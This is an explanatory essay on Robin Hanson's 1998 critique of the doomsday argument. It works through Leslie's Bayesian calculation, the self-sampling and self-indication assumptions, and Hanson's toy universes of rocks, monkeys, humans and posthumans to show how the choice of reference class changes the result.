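# Robin Hanson's critique of the doomsday argument's reference classes

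## What is the doomsday argument, and what did Hanson dispute?

The doomsday argument uses probability to reason about how long humanity will last. It starts from the fact that something like 60 billion humans have lived so far. People alive today will turn out to have been among the very first humans if humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, but fairly ordinary in birth order if it dies out within a century or so. Proponents take this as a reason to think an early end is more probable than a study of wars, plagues and asteroids alone would suggest. Philosophers and physicists have argued over the reasoning since the 1980s, and most people who encounter it feel sure it is wrong but disagree about where the error lies. In *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (1998), a short essay, Robin Hanson, an economist trained in physics, tries to find the faulty step.

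### From urns to birth ranks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hanson's main opponent in 1998, opens *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996) with two urns. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You don't know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7. How likely is it that the left urn holds ten balls?

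Before the draw, the probability that the urn held ten balls was 50%. This is the prior, and the probability after taking the draw into account is the posterior. Bayes' theorem turns the prior into the posterior by weighting each hypothesis by how probable it made what you saw. The chance of drawing number 7 is 1/10 from an urn with ten balls and 1/1,000,000 from an urn with a million. The posterior for ten balls is therefore ½ × 1/10, divided by the sum of ½ × 1/10 and ½ × 1/1,000,000, which comes to 99.999%.

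In the doomsday argument, people take the place of the balls. Your number is your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, which is roughly 60 billion. The urns are two possible human histories, a short one with few people and a long one with many. A rank of 60 billion is more likely in the short history than in the long one, just as ball number 7 was more likely to come from the small urn. Proponents conclude that you should raise your probability for the short history.

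A common objection is that any particular birth rank is very improbable, so having an improbable one can't tell you anything. Bostrom replies that the shift in the odds depends on how improbable your rank is on one hypothesis compared with the other, rather than on its improbability alone.

### Leslie's calculation

The fullest defence of the argument comes from the philosopher John Leslie, who puts it in this Bayesian form. Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), from the book *Anthropic Bias*, works Leslie's version through with round numbers. Suppose that only two totals are possible: either 200 billion humans will ever have lived, or 200 trillion. Suppose also that you have looked into germ warfare, asteroid impacts and the rest, and on that basis, leaving your birth rank aside, you give the smaller total a probability of 5% and the larger one 95%. If 200 billion people ever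 live, the chance of being the one with your particular rank is 1 in 200 billion; if 200 trillion live, it is 1 in 200 trillion. Then:

P(200 billion, given your rank) = (0.05 ÷ 200 billion) / (0.05 ÷ 200 billion + 0.95 ÷ 200 trillion) ≈ 0.98

The chance of the early end has risen from 5% to 98%. The reason is easier to see in odds. You began with odds of 1 to 19 on the smaller total. The larger total is a thousand times the smaller, so your rank is a thousand times as likely if the smaller total is correct. Multiplying the starting odds by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 19, or about 53 to 1, in favour of the smaller total.

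The 98% is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the two totals are toy hypotheses and the 5% is only an example. Leslie defends the shift toward the smaller total, whatever the starting point, but a sufficiently confident optimist can accept that shift and still think the smaller total unlikely. With the same two totals, someone who initially gave the smaller one a chance of one in a million would end at about one in a thousand (these figures are not Bostrom's). Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2002), makes the same thousandfold comparison and notes that the short history ends up nearly certain unless its prior was around one in a thousand or lower.

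A small total number of humans also doesn't have to mean a catastrophe. The calculation concerns how many people there will be, not directly when they will live. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter, in *Anthropic principle in cosmology* (2004), allows for either a fairly sudden cut-off or an earlier decline in numbers that could be drawn out. Bostrom adds the possibility that humans turn into "posthumans", successors so altered that they no longer count as the same kind of being. Leslie concludes that if the risks are greater than we thought, we have more reason to reduce them. Reducing them lowers the prior probability of doom, and therefore the posterior.

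### Who thought of it, and how Gott's version differs

Carter had the idea first, in the early 1980s according to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, but did not publish it. Leslie, who had heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler, published it in 1989 and later wrote more than a dozen papers and a book, *The End of the World* (1996). The physicist H. B. Nielsen seems to have thought of it too, perhaps under Tipler's influence. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott independently discovered a version and published it in *Nature* in 1993.

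Gott's version uses no empirical prior. If you come upon something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of that life, in which case its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott liked to illustrate the rule with the Berlin Wall, which was about eight years old when he saw it in 1969. The 50% range, from a third of the past to three times the past, would have given it between three and 24 more years, and it came down after 20. To apply the rule to humanity, we have to count births instead of years, because most people who have ever lived came late in a growing population. If there have been 60 billion births so far, the 95% range for future births is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion.

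Gott's rule can mislead when we have other relevant information, as Bostrom illustrates with a plot to blow up Stonehenge. A conspirator with explosives in the truck and detonators in a suitcase should not expect the stones to stand for another few thousand years just because they have already stood that long. Gott could restrict the rule to cases where we know nothing else relevant, but then it would not apply to humanity's future. This seems a decisive objection to Gott's version as a forecast for our species, but it doesn't affect Leslie's, because Leslie includes everything we know about the dangers in the prior. Hanson disputes reasoning of Leslie's kind.

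### The assumption that carries the weight

In the urn game, somebody draws a ball at random, but nobody drew you from the human race. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) takes the place of that draw. It says that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class who ever actually exist. The reference class is the set of beings or things from which you treat yourself as randomly drawn. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, refers to "all observers in a suitable reference class", and much of the difficulty is in deciding which class is suitable.

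Bayes' theorem and the arithmetic in Leslie's calculation are sound, but the result also depends on SSA and the choice of reference class. SSA supplies the two chances, 1 in 200 billion and 1 in 200 trillion. Without it, there is no reason to put those numbers, or any others in the same ratio, into the formula. The reference class determines who is counted in the totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion. It could include only *Homo sapiens*, or also our ape-like ancestors, intelligent aliens, or posthumans. Each choice changes the totals and can change one's rank among those counted.

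Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* argues for SSA with an example of a hundred people in a hundred cubicles, 90 of which are blue on the outside and ten red. If each person reasons as a random member of the hundred and bets that their own cubicle is blue, 90 of them win. If they all toss a coin to choose a color instead, only about half do. In a second example, a coin toss decides whether a hundred people come into existence, one in each numbered cubicle, or only ten, in cubicles 1 to 10. You step outside and find that yours is number 7. By SSA, this is ten times as likely if there are ten people as if there are a hundred, so the probability of ten people rises from 50% to about 91%.

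The reasoning in the first case, with the blue and red cubicles, is hard to reject. The second case, with the numbered cubicles, is much closer to the doomsday argument because the number of observers is uncertain, but the reasoning is less plausible there. A hundred people exist in the first case whatever happens, whereas 90 of them may never exist in the second, so one might think that being alive at all is already evidence about how the coin fell.

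Someone can use SSA without believing that a literal lottery took place. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compare it to giving each of three doors an equal chance of hiding a prize because we don't know where the prize is, without supposing that anybody placed it at random. Their paper, from October 2026, also offers a new treatment of the reference class, which shows that researchers are still working on the problem nearly three decades after Hanson's essay.

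### What Hanson asked for

Hanson had spent four years doing research in Bayesian statistics at NASA before turning to economics, and the essay shows it. He found many of the proponents' qualitative arguments hard to follow and wanted the whole thing in the form that decision theorists use when the possibilities are finite in number:

1. List the possible states of the world. The full list is the state space.
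2. Assign a prior probability to each state.
3. For each agent in each state, say which other states the agent can exclude on the basis of what he or she observes.
4. Strike out the excluded states and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add to one. Those are the agent's posteriors.

Hanson grants that the proponents had written down conditional probabilities, but he objects that they had never described their state space in enough detail for him to judge whether their priors were reasonable. Putting Bostrom's two totals through the four steps shows why this detail matters so much (Hanson uses a different example).

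Suppose first that the state space has just two members, "200 billion humans" and "200 trillion humans", with priors of 5% and 95%. You observe that you are about the 60 billionth human. Both histories contain a 60 billionth human, so you can't exclude either one and have no probabilities to rescale. The chance of the smaller total therefore stays at 5% instead of rising as the doomsday argument claims.

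To get the 98%, you have to lengthen the list so that each state specifies both how many humans there will be and which of them you are. The smaller total then has 200 billion states, which share the 5% equally, and the larger has 200 trillion, which share the 95% equally. Learning your rank rules out all but two states, one for each total. Because the 5% was divided among a thousandth as many states, the remaining state for the smaller total is about 53 times as probable as the other, which gives the smaller total a probability of 98%.

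The four steps don't require anyone to lengthen the list, or to divide the probability that way if they do. The 5% also means different things on the two lists. On the short list, it is the probability of a small total before considering who, if anyone, will live. On the long list, it is the probability of a small total for someone who already assumes she is one of the humans but doesn't know which.

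In an exchange that Hanson posted on 26 August 1998, Bostrom made the same complaint about Hanson, remarking that "we're still waiting for a coherently specified state space". Hanson answered that standard models of our prospects already exist and do not imply doom soon, so anyone who disagrees must dispute their states, their priors or their assumptions about what people can observe. Hanson seems to have the stronger case on this point, because what he calls the standard analysis may be mistaken, but its assumptions are explicit. That analysis estimates the chance of doom from its possible causes, given only that humanity has lasted until now.

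### The essay and its circumstances

The essay grew out of a dispute on a mailing list. Bostrom raised the argument there in July 1997, in the post *The Doomsday argument* (1997), as a possible refutation of the core of transhumanism, the hope that technology will carry humanity far beyond its present limits. The subject came up again in August 1998, when Hanson was a health policy scholar at Berkeley. After a day reading Leslie's book, Bostrom's paper and two others, Hanson posted his first full list of objections on 14 August: the argument may point to change rather than doom; our position in time biases our idea of creatures "like us"; it is hard to produce a large effect in a formal model; and the argument presupposes that one was bound to exist. Hanson's *Doomsday Example* (1998) followed four days later, with a first draft of the miniature universes of rocks, monkeys and humans that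 the essay would use. The essay is dated 27 August, though he had announced it to the list the day before. Hanson's *Doomsday Closing Argument* (1998) followed on 30 August.

No journal published Hanson's critique. His own publication list includes several unpublished papers from 1998 but not this one. Bostrom's Anthropic Preprint Archive carries it, with the comment that Hanson seems to commit himself to the self-indication assumption (SIA), the view that one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. Most of its readers probably came in August 2007, when the economics blog Marginal Revolution linked to it under the title *Robin Hanson crushes the Doomsday Argument*, remarking that it was not new but that few of the blog's readers would know it. Within days, God Plays Dice's *Another shot at the Doomsday argument* (2007) also discussed it and noted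 that one could apply the reasoning to years as easily as to births.

Hanson disputes both the argument's prior and its reference class. He holds that our ordinary estimates of the probability of doom suit someone who does not yet know whether humanity will last long enough for her to be born, and that proponents wrongly assign them to someone who knows she is alive but has forgotten when. He also finds no satisfactory principle for choosing the reference class of "creatures like us", and argues that if we describe our place in the universe in physical terms, so that each of us might have been a rock, the extra probability of doom disappears.

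Hanson gave the first more weight than the second. His closing statement is entirely about the first. When Bostrom discussed the second at length in his summary of 31 August, Hanson replied that he had omitted it because he did not think it was central.

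## Does being born early show that humanity will end soon?

When a population grows exponentially and then ends suddenly, most of its members live shortly before the end. If you join a pyramid investment scheme, for instance, it will probably collapse before it has doubled many more times. Hanson opens his essay with this intuition and grants that, all else being equal, it supports the doomsday argument. But he replies that we usually know things that show we are not random members of the group. The editor of a fashion magazine has reason to think she hears of fashions early, while someone who never reads such magazines probably hears of them late. Similarly, he argues that ordinary estimates of the chance of doom imply that we live earlier than a random human would.

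### The growth example

Suppose that human population grows exponentially and that doom comes when it reaches 10^d. Our prior for d is uniform from 0 to 20. On the standard analysis, today's population of about 10^10 rules out only the values below 10, so d is now uniform from 10 to 20. The median is 15, which gives an even chance that the population will grow at least 100,000-fold before the end.

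Hanson does not calculate what the doomsday argument would imply under the same prior. In exponential growth, the number of people who ever live is roughly proportional to the final population, so the chance of being any particular one of them is proportional to 10^-d. If we weight the values of d from 10 to 20 by this chance, the probability that the population will grow by more than a factor of g is almost exactly 1/g. Apart from the 100,000, the figures below are not Hanson's.

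| | Standard analysis | Doomsday argument |
|---|---|---|
| Median growth before the end | 100,000-fold | 2-fold |
| Chance that the population never doubles again | 3% | 50% |
| Chance of more than 100,000-fold growth | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |

The size of the gap counts against Hanson's complaint that formal models rarely produce a large effect. To support that complaint, he had cited a calculation by Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver in which a low birth rank changed the expected total population by less than a factor of ten. Bostrom replied that this factor grows with the logarithm of the largest total allowed and so has no upper limit. Hanson conceded the point but noted that logarithms grow very slowly. But Korb and Oliver had made every total equally likely, which puts most of the prior probability on very large totals. The growth example spreads the prior evenly over powers of ten, and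 its effect is enormous.

Most people live near the end of their history, but Hanson answers that most people also live in histories that come close to the largest size the prior allows. In his example, most people live after the population has passed 10^19, so anyone who lives when it is 10^10 already knows that she is unusually early.

A proponent of the doomsday argument agrees that we are early, but adds that our position is less surprising if d is 11 than if it is 19, so we should lean toward 11. The standard analysis leaves out that step, and the example alone doesn't justify leaving it out.

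In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom also denies that extra knowledge stops us from treating ourselves as a random sample. A ball drawn from an urn is still a random draw after you read its number, or even examine it under an atomic force microscope. Likewise, if you did not know whether Sweden or the United States had more people, finding that you were a Swede would be some evidence that Sweden had more. Learning your employer, family tree and genome would not weaken that evidence, because extra information matters only when it bears directly on the hypothesis.

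Bostrom is right about this, but some of what we know bears on the hypothesis. In *Reasoning about doom*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a bacterial colony that has doubled every hour for days. We expect it to keep growing, and humanity's past growth similarly favours a larger future population, although we also know that such growth can't continue forever. Leslie can include all of this in his prior, which changes the starting probabilities but doesn't remove the shift toward early doom.

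Schwarz therefore suggests a cleaner case. A device will destroy humanity if a certain unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure that humanity survives across the planets for millions of years if it is odd. The prior probability of each outcome is plainly 50%. Once we take our birth rank into account, the doomsday argument implies that the digit is almost certainly even. That seems unreasonable, but to reject it we need a reason not to shift from 50%. Hanson offers one in his reply to the amnesia argument.

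### What should someone with amnesia believe?

Proponents defend the shift by asking us to imagine that we have forgotten our place in history. Suppose a woman who has forgotten hers holds the standard prior, with d uniform from 0 to 20. If she learned that the population was already 10^18, she could rule out early doom. Learning that it is small must therefore make early doom seem more likely to her, since otherwise learning the population could make her more hopeful but never less. When she hears that the population is 10^10, she should expect doom fairly soon. She now knows exactly what we know, and Bostrom argued on 17 August that you should adopt any probability you would prescribe to someone just like you with the same information.

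Hanson agrees that a person who learns she was born early should expect doom sooner, but he disputes her starting point. Before she learns the date, she already knows that she is alive, which she would not be if doom had come before her birth. Her existence therefore suggests a larger population, so she should start out more optimistic than the standard prior implies.

Hanson gives the example of a musician who wakes up hung over in a hotel room, remembering only that she is on tour. One quarter of musicians have lasting careers, and they spend three times as many days in hotels on tour as the rest. Out of 100 musicians, the 25 with lasting careers account for 75 units of hotel time, as do the 75 one-hit wonders. She should therefore put her chance of a lasting career at 50%, not 25%.

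To extend the example with numbers that are not Hanson's, suppose a one-hit wonder spends 30 nights on tour and a lasting star spends 90. The musician now learns that this is the tenth night of her touring life. That night is one of 30 for a one-hit wonder but one of 90 for a star, so the odds shift three to one toward the short career, and her chance of a lasting one returns to 25%. This makes her more pessimistic, but it only cancels the optimism she gained from waking in a hotel room.

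### How the two updates cancel

The growth example works in the same way. Compare d = 12 with d = 15:

1. Before we consider who, if anyone, will live, the two values are equally likely.
2. The woman learns that she is alive, but not when. A history that ends at 10^15 has about a thousand times as many people as one that ends at 10^12, and so a thousand times as many chances to include her. That makes d = 15 a thousand times as likely as d = 12. In general, the probability of d is now proportional to 10^d, and about 90% of it lies above d = 19.
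3. She learns that the population is 10^10. Values of d below 10 drop out. For the rest, the chance of living at just this point is proportional to 10^-d, so it is a thousand times smaller for d = 15 than for d = 12.
4. Since 10^d × 10^-d = 1, the two values are equally likely again. The result is uniform from 10 to 20, with a median growth factor of 100,000.

After the second step, Hanson remarks, she expects doom to be both near and very late, meaning that she probably lives close to the end of a very large history. Learning the true population then greatly surprises her and makes her far more pessimistic. Hanson saw this as no reason to be pessimistic himself, writing, "After all, I don't have amnesia."

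The second step, which weights each history by its population, is an application of the self-indication assumption (SIA). Ken Olum, a cosmologist, shows in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that the cancellation does not depend on the details of any example. Let P(a) be the prior probability of a history a, and N(a) the number of people in it. Then:

P(a, given that I exist) ∝ N(a) × P(a)

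P(my birth rank, given a) = 1/N(a)

P(a, given my birth rank) ∝ 1/N(a) × N(a) × P(a) = P(a)

In Leslie's calculation, the odds on the larger total start at 19 to 1. Your existence raises them to 19,000 to 1, and your birth rank brings them back to 19 to 1, so the chance of the smaller total is still 5%.

Others raised this objection before Hanson. Bostrom credits Dennis Dieks, a philosopher of physics, with something like it in 1992, and says that Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, first showed that the cancellation is exact. These three physicists distinguish the probability that a history contains N people from the probability that you find yourself in a history of N people. They compare this to choosing between a short road and a long one. A road picked at random is equally likely to be either one, but a house picked at random is probably on the long road. If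 you then learn that the house is fifth from the north end, the two roads are equally likely again, because each has exactly one house in that position. Kopf and colleagues claimed that anyone who starts from the probabilities of the histories themselves does not need the doomsday argument, but they did not claim to have proved it wrong.

Hanson had read their paper by 14 August 1998. He found it much more reasonable to make the probability of a universe proportional to its population, and added, "I buy it even if the different universes are only 'possible'". Twelve days later he was less willing to put his case that way, writing that he did not know how to do inference with "axioms" like SIA, only with state spaces, priors and what each agent can exclude.

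Hanson doesn't need SIA to say what someone who knows the date should believe. If each state is simply a value of d, we exclude the values below 10 and rescale the probabilities of the rest. But he also has to say what the woman with amnesia should believe, and his answer weights each history by its population. So Bostrom seems justified in saying that Hanson accepts SIA. Hanson replied the same day and did not dispute this.

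### Can your own existence be evidence?

The musician's reasoning is uncontroversial because both kinds of musician exist and fill real hotel rooms. Humanity has only one history, which is either long or short. To apply the same reasoning to it, we have to count people who would live only if humanity lasts just as we count people who actually live.

Olum illustrates the disagreement with a variation on the numbered cubicles, in which God creates ten people if a coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. If God created both groups, everyone would agree that, before seeing your room number, you probably belong to the larger one. When only one group exists, the answer depends on which of two experiments the situation resembles. In one, the experimenter fills the rooms by drawing people at random from a large pool, so being in a room favours tails by 100 to 1. In the other, she guarantees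 you a place however the coin lands, so being in a room is no evidence about the coin. Olum objects that the guarantee cannot hold for everyone. If the coin lands heads there are only ten places, so at most nine other people could have the same guarantee, whereas everyone God creates is in the same position.

Bostrom thought the random draw was misleading for a different reason. He argued that Hanson was not a random sample from all possible observers, because only real people can pick themselves out as samples: "You cannot forget that you exist!" Bostrom later compared the question to a heavenly messenger who chooses a possible person at random and checks whether that person exists. The messenger might find that the person doesn't exist, but you could never learn that about yourself. When Hanson first encountered the argument, he could make no sense of it and answered that he could not "just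 assume that I would exist".

My presence may tell me something even though I can't observe my own absence. Bostrom allows a person's existence to count against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers at all, although nobody could observe that outcome either. But he denies that existence favours many observers over a few. Olum finds an odd jump in this position. Suppose a fair coin toss produces ten billion people on tails and a known number, N, on heads. If N is zero, you can be sure of tails. If N is one, Bostrom's view puts the chance of heads at 50% before you see your room number. On SIA, the chance rises smoothly from zero as N increases. Olum's argument is the stronger one, but it shows only that Bostrom's view is awkward, not that SIA is true.

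Leslie objects, in a passage Kopf and colleagues quote, that SIA treats us as if we had once been "immaterial souls" hoping for bodies, with better prospects the more bodies there were. Hanson objects to the doomsday argument in almost the same way, finding its prior hard to justify without souls waiting for God to assign them bodies. The objection doesn't weaken either position much, because both sides can restate their rules as ways of assigning probabilities, without any souls.

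Dieks (2007) thinks that he can do without SIA altogether. In *Reasoning about the future*, he argues that forgetting the date should change our beliefs drastically and that learning it again reverses the change. He connects this with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers put a woman to sleep and wake her once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of each waking. When she wakes, she has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Dieks holds that anyone who answers one third should find the doomsday argument ineffective, while anyone who answers one half should accept that doom is imminent.

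*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends the answer of one third, following the philosopher Adam Elga. If the coin landed tails, the present waking is equally likely to be either of the two. The researchers could also toss the coin after the Monday waking, so if today is Monday, heads and tails are equally likely. Each of the three possible wakings therefore has a probability of one third, and the coin lands heads in only one of them. This gives SIA some indirect support. But Sleeping Beauty exists however the coin lands, so one could accept one third here and still refuse to count people who may never live.

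### The presumptuous philosopher and the infinite universe

In cosmology, SIA leads to a strange result that Bostrom uses against it. In the thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the theories of everything to two, which the evidence supports equally. T1 implies a trillion trillion observers in the cosmos, and T2 implies a trillion trillion trillion. Before the physicists can run an experiment to decide between them, a presumptuous philosopher says it is unnecessary, because T2 has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore about a trillion times as likely. The doomsday shift can't undo this conclusion, since we don't know our birth rank among all the observers in the cosmos.

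Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories have equal priors. But he suggests that we might give lower priors to theories that propose larger universes, just as we trust a stranger less the more money he promises in return for a dollar. This is a sensible view of priors, but Monton (2002) points out in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* that it changes Bostrom's example instead of answering it.

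Bradley Monton tries to save SIA by showing that the doomsday shift works with any property that you know you have and that equally many people would have on either hypothesis, not just a birth rank. His example was being alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, for one minute on 9 April 2002. The more people ever live, the smaller the chance of being that person, just as with a particular birth rank. As long as T1 and T2 agree about how many observers occupy some region, finding yourself there favours T1 by a factor of a trillion and cancels the presumptuous philosopher's preference for T2.

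Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, replies that Monton's example contains implicit knowledge of birth rank, and that its result depends entirely on this knowledge. In a note in his Anthropic Preprint Archive, Bostrom adds that everyone comes from some region, so if the argument worked, every observer would have a reason to favour T1, whatever her evidence. This is a serious difficulty for Monton. The larger cosmos contains many regions that the smaller one lacks, and an observer can't tell whether hers is among them. Defenders of SIA probably have to accept the philosopher's conclusion.

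In the extreme case of a universe with infinitely many observers, SIA raises any prior probability above zero to one. On 16 August Hanson granted that if infinite universes are possible, we are "most probably" in one. Bostrom answered that SIA makes it certain, so you could settle the size of the universe without observing it. He wrote, "Try sell that idea to the physicists!" By 18 August Hanson had accepted the stronger result but found it no more troubling than other puzzles about probability and infinity. He added that evidence might still influence whether the prior was zero. But in the essay nine days later, Hanson listed the result among the problems with his own physical way of extending the state space, and said he would return to the standard way if those problems could not be overcome.

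Bostrom drew a further conclusion from it on 28 August. Most people think the universe may be finite or infinite, so they can't have been using SIA all along, and Hanson can't present the calculation for the woman with amnesia as the usual view. That is a fair point about what people believed, but their estimates of extinction risk can be sound even if they never applied the same principle to cosmology. Infinity is also a problem for the doomsday argument. Bostrom noted that if there are infinitely many observers, everyone is "infinitely early", so perhaps nothing follows from our being early.

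At the end of the debate, Bostrom called his objections to SIA "inconclusive" and said that he and Hanson differed only in how strongly they believed it. In *Anthropic Bias*, he added the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment to his case against SIA and concluded that we should reject it.

### Where the argument over SIA stands now

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (Adelstein 2024), the most forceful recent defence of SIA, argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument, along with strange predictions about chance events. For example, a device might be built to destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. If humanity would otherwise have a vast future, people who reject SIA should expect 47, because we were born early. SIA never leads to such predictions, because the two updates cancel for anything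 that affects only how many people live after us. It can make us confident about past events or the size of the cosmos, but Adelstein regards that as ordinary inference from evidence we have. He adds that nobody should be certain of SIA, so even its supporters should let the physicists run their experiment.

SSA has its own version of the presumptuous philosopher. Suppose archaeologists find strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us. Someone using SSA would have to tell them that their data are probably wrong, since otherwise we would have been born surprisingly late. If both assumptions allow philosophers to overrule scientists, that problem alone isn't a reason to prefer one over the other.

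Brewer and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the doomsday shift survives. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability that you would be the one selected from everyone who exists. Your memories include your birth rank, so only one place in history could be yours, and a longer future does not raise the first probability. The second is 1/N, where N is the number of humans who ever live, so it is higher if humanity ends sooner. Neal uses only the first probability and gets no such shift. Brewer and colleagues object that his method has the same fault as SIA. In one of their examples, a person starts with a very open mind about how often life arises on suitable planets. Under Neal's method, her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that it arises on more than one in a thousand of them.

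They describe the 1/N factor as "relatively modest", but in Leslie's calculation it changes the odds a thousandfold. Their reason for including it also relates to Olum's two experiments. They imagine a computer simulation that, if any beings arise in it, selects one at random and reports its details. Such a program always reports on somebody unless the simulated universe is empty, so receiving a report is little evidence of how many beings there are. Adelstein instead says that "wherever I exist, I'll be the first to know". On that view, nobody has to select me, so the 1/N factor doesn't belong in the calculation.

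SIA may also conflict with what astronomers see. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that SIA favours a universe crowded with civilizations, although searches have so far found none. The searches have covered only a small part of the possible signals from the sky, but the paper concludes that a supporter of SIA would need some process that limits the number of observers.

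## What belongs in the reference class, and how much does the choice matter?

The size of the doomsday shift depends on who belongs to the reference class. Hanson shows how much this choice can matter with a model small enough to work out by hand.

### Four small universes

Each universe in the model has four places and five times, making 20 slots that each hold a dead rock, a monkey, a human or a posthuman. In the universe without humans, monkeys appear and nothing cleverer evolves. In "doom soon", a single human appears at time 3 and is dead by time 4, while the monkeys survive. In "doom later", humans displace the monkeys at time 4, and by time 5 nothing is alive. The posthuman universe matches "doom later" through time 4, but at time 5 posthumans fill all four places.

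| Universe | Rocks | Monkeys | Humans | Posthumans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No humans | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Doom soon | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Doom later | 14 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Posthumans | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose all four universes are equally likely and you know you are a human at time 3. You can rule out the universe without humans. The other three look exactly alike up to that time, so the standard analysis gives each of them, including doom soon, a probability of 1/3.

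As Hanson reconstructs it, the doomsday argument instead divides each universe's probability equally among the members of the reference class who live there. If the class consists of humans and posthumans, the one member in doom soon gets the whole 1/4, the three in doom later get 1/12 each, and the seven in the posthuman universe get 1/28 each. Knowing that you are a human at time 3 leaves one possibility in each universe, and doom soon then has 68% of the remaining probability. Hanson's printed figure of 72% is a slip, since his own formula, 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/7), comes to 21/31.

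He then repeats the calculation with a narrower class and a wider one:

| Reference class | Members in doom soon | Members in doom later | Members in posthuman universe | Chance of doom soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1 | 3 | 3 | 60% |
| Humans and posthumans | 1 | 3 | 7 | 68% |
| Monkeys, humans and posthumans | 8 | 6 | 10 | 32% |

Counting monkeys brings the chance of doom soon slightly below the standard 1/3, because more monkeys survive when humans die out early. All three classes in the table still make a posthuman universe less likely, but by very different amounts. Its chance falls from 1/3 on the standard analysis to 20%, 10% and 26% (these percentages are not Hanson's).

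The effect can be far larger with realistic numbers. In Leslie's calculation, the chance that only 200 billion humans will ever live rises from 5% to 98%, because the alternative is a thousand times as many. Suppose we change his example by adding 200 trillion earlier animals to the class. They have already lived whatever happens to us, so the total is about 200 trillion if human history is short and 400 trillion if it is long. The ratio falls from a thousand to about two, and the chance of a short history rises only from 5% to about 10%, so anyone using the 98% figure needs a reason to exclude the animals.

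### What Hanson found wrong with the choice

Hanson found no satisfactory principle for choosing a reference class, and he suspected that the usual choice flatters the people who make it. People who consider themselves educated tend to draw the line at their own level of education, which lets them compare their group favourably with everyone below it. Humans may do the same when they define "creatures like us" as anything almost as intelligent as they are, or more so. Hanson had already said in his first list of objections that it was unfair to use the last big change in intelligence as the boundary. He thought it better to exclude smarter creatures as well as dumber ones.

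In the model, the flattering class of humans and posthumans gives the most alarming answer. A suspicious motive for choosing a class makes the lack of a principle for choosing one more worrying, though it doesn't show that the class is wrong.

The universe without humans raises a different problem. If only humans and posthumans belong to the reference class, this universe has no members among whom to divide its probability, so the recipe can't assign it one. Someone who already knows she is human doesn't need that probability, but we need it to work out what our existence implies about how easily intelligent life evolves. When he and Hanson discussed an earlier version with three universes, Bostrom proposed giving each an equal share, striking out the one without humans on learning that you exist, and scaling up the rest. This works once we know which universes have no members, but Bostrom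 admitted, in a passage Hanson quoted, that he was unsure what to do about the monkeys.

Hanson thought his objection to the picture of souls waiting for bodies might be the most important, and he tried to replace that picture with a physical one.

### "I could have been a rock"

Hanson argues that our being conscious makes no difference to the universe, so we should describe its possible states in physical terms and only then look for the features that interest us. A human is a set of atoms arranged in a certain way at a certain time. The same atoms could have formed a monkey or a rock, and in that sense "I could have been a rock". He therefore allows "I" to occupy any of the 20 slots in any of the four universes, and gives all 80 combinations the same probability. Knowing that you are a human at time 3 leaves one combination each for doom soon, doom later and the posthuman universe, so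 the chance of doom soon is 1/3, as in the standard analysis.

This prior treats existence as evidence, just as Hanson did with the musician in the hotel room. If you knew only that you were human, there would be one remaining slot in doom soon and three in each of the other two universes, so the chance of doom soon would be 1/7. Learning that it is time 3 would then raise it to 1/3. (The 1/7 is not Hanson's.)

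All four universes are the same size, however, and Hanson admitted that the method seems difficult to use when they are not. Suppose we add 20 slots of rock to the posthuman universe (this variation is also not his). If all 100 combinations of universe and slot are now equally likely, the chance of doom soon is still 1/3 for a human at time 3. But the extra rock gives the posthuman universe a probability of 40%, and each of the others 20%, before you know anything about yourself.

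We could instead start by giving each universe 25%. We would then divide the posthuman universe's share among 40 slots, so its human at time 3 would have half the probability of the corresponding human in doom soon or doom later. The chance of doom soon becomes 40%, and the chance of a posthuman future falls to 20%. The extra rocks have become evidence about our future, although they don't affect whether humanity survives.

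### Do stones count as evidence?

Bostrom had already made this point on the mailing list. He imagined two equally probable worlds, one with only a hundred humans, the other with a hundred humans and a million stones. If all you know is that you are human, he said, you should still give each world a probability of 1/2. That is right only if there was no chance that you would be a stone.

Hanson answered that his prior also gives 1/2. Equal weight on slots makes the stony world about 10,000 times as probable at the outset, but a random slot is also about 10,000 times less likely to hold a human there, so finding that you are human makes the two worlds equally probable. Bostrom objected that this changed the example, since he had stipulated that the worlds were equally probable to begin with, as they would be if, for example, a random process had an even chance of producing either one. Hanson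 then conceded, in a message that Bostrom quoted, that with this prior, being human strongly suggests the world without stones. With the example's numbers, the probability of that world is about 99.99%.

Bostrom tried to show that reasoning as if you might have been a stone would mislead most people who did it. Suppose a random process creates a thousand small universes. Each has a 10% chance of containing ten humans and nothing else, and a 90% chance of containing ten humans and a trillion trillion stones. About 900 of the universes will have stones, and about 90% of all humans will live in those. Yet if you might have been a stone, being human seems to show that you live in one of the hundred or so universes without stones. If everyone reasoned this way, about 90% of them would be wrong.

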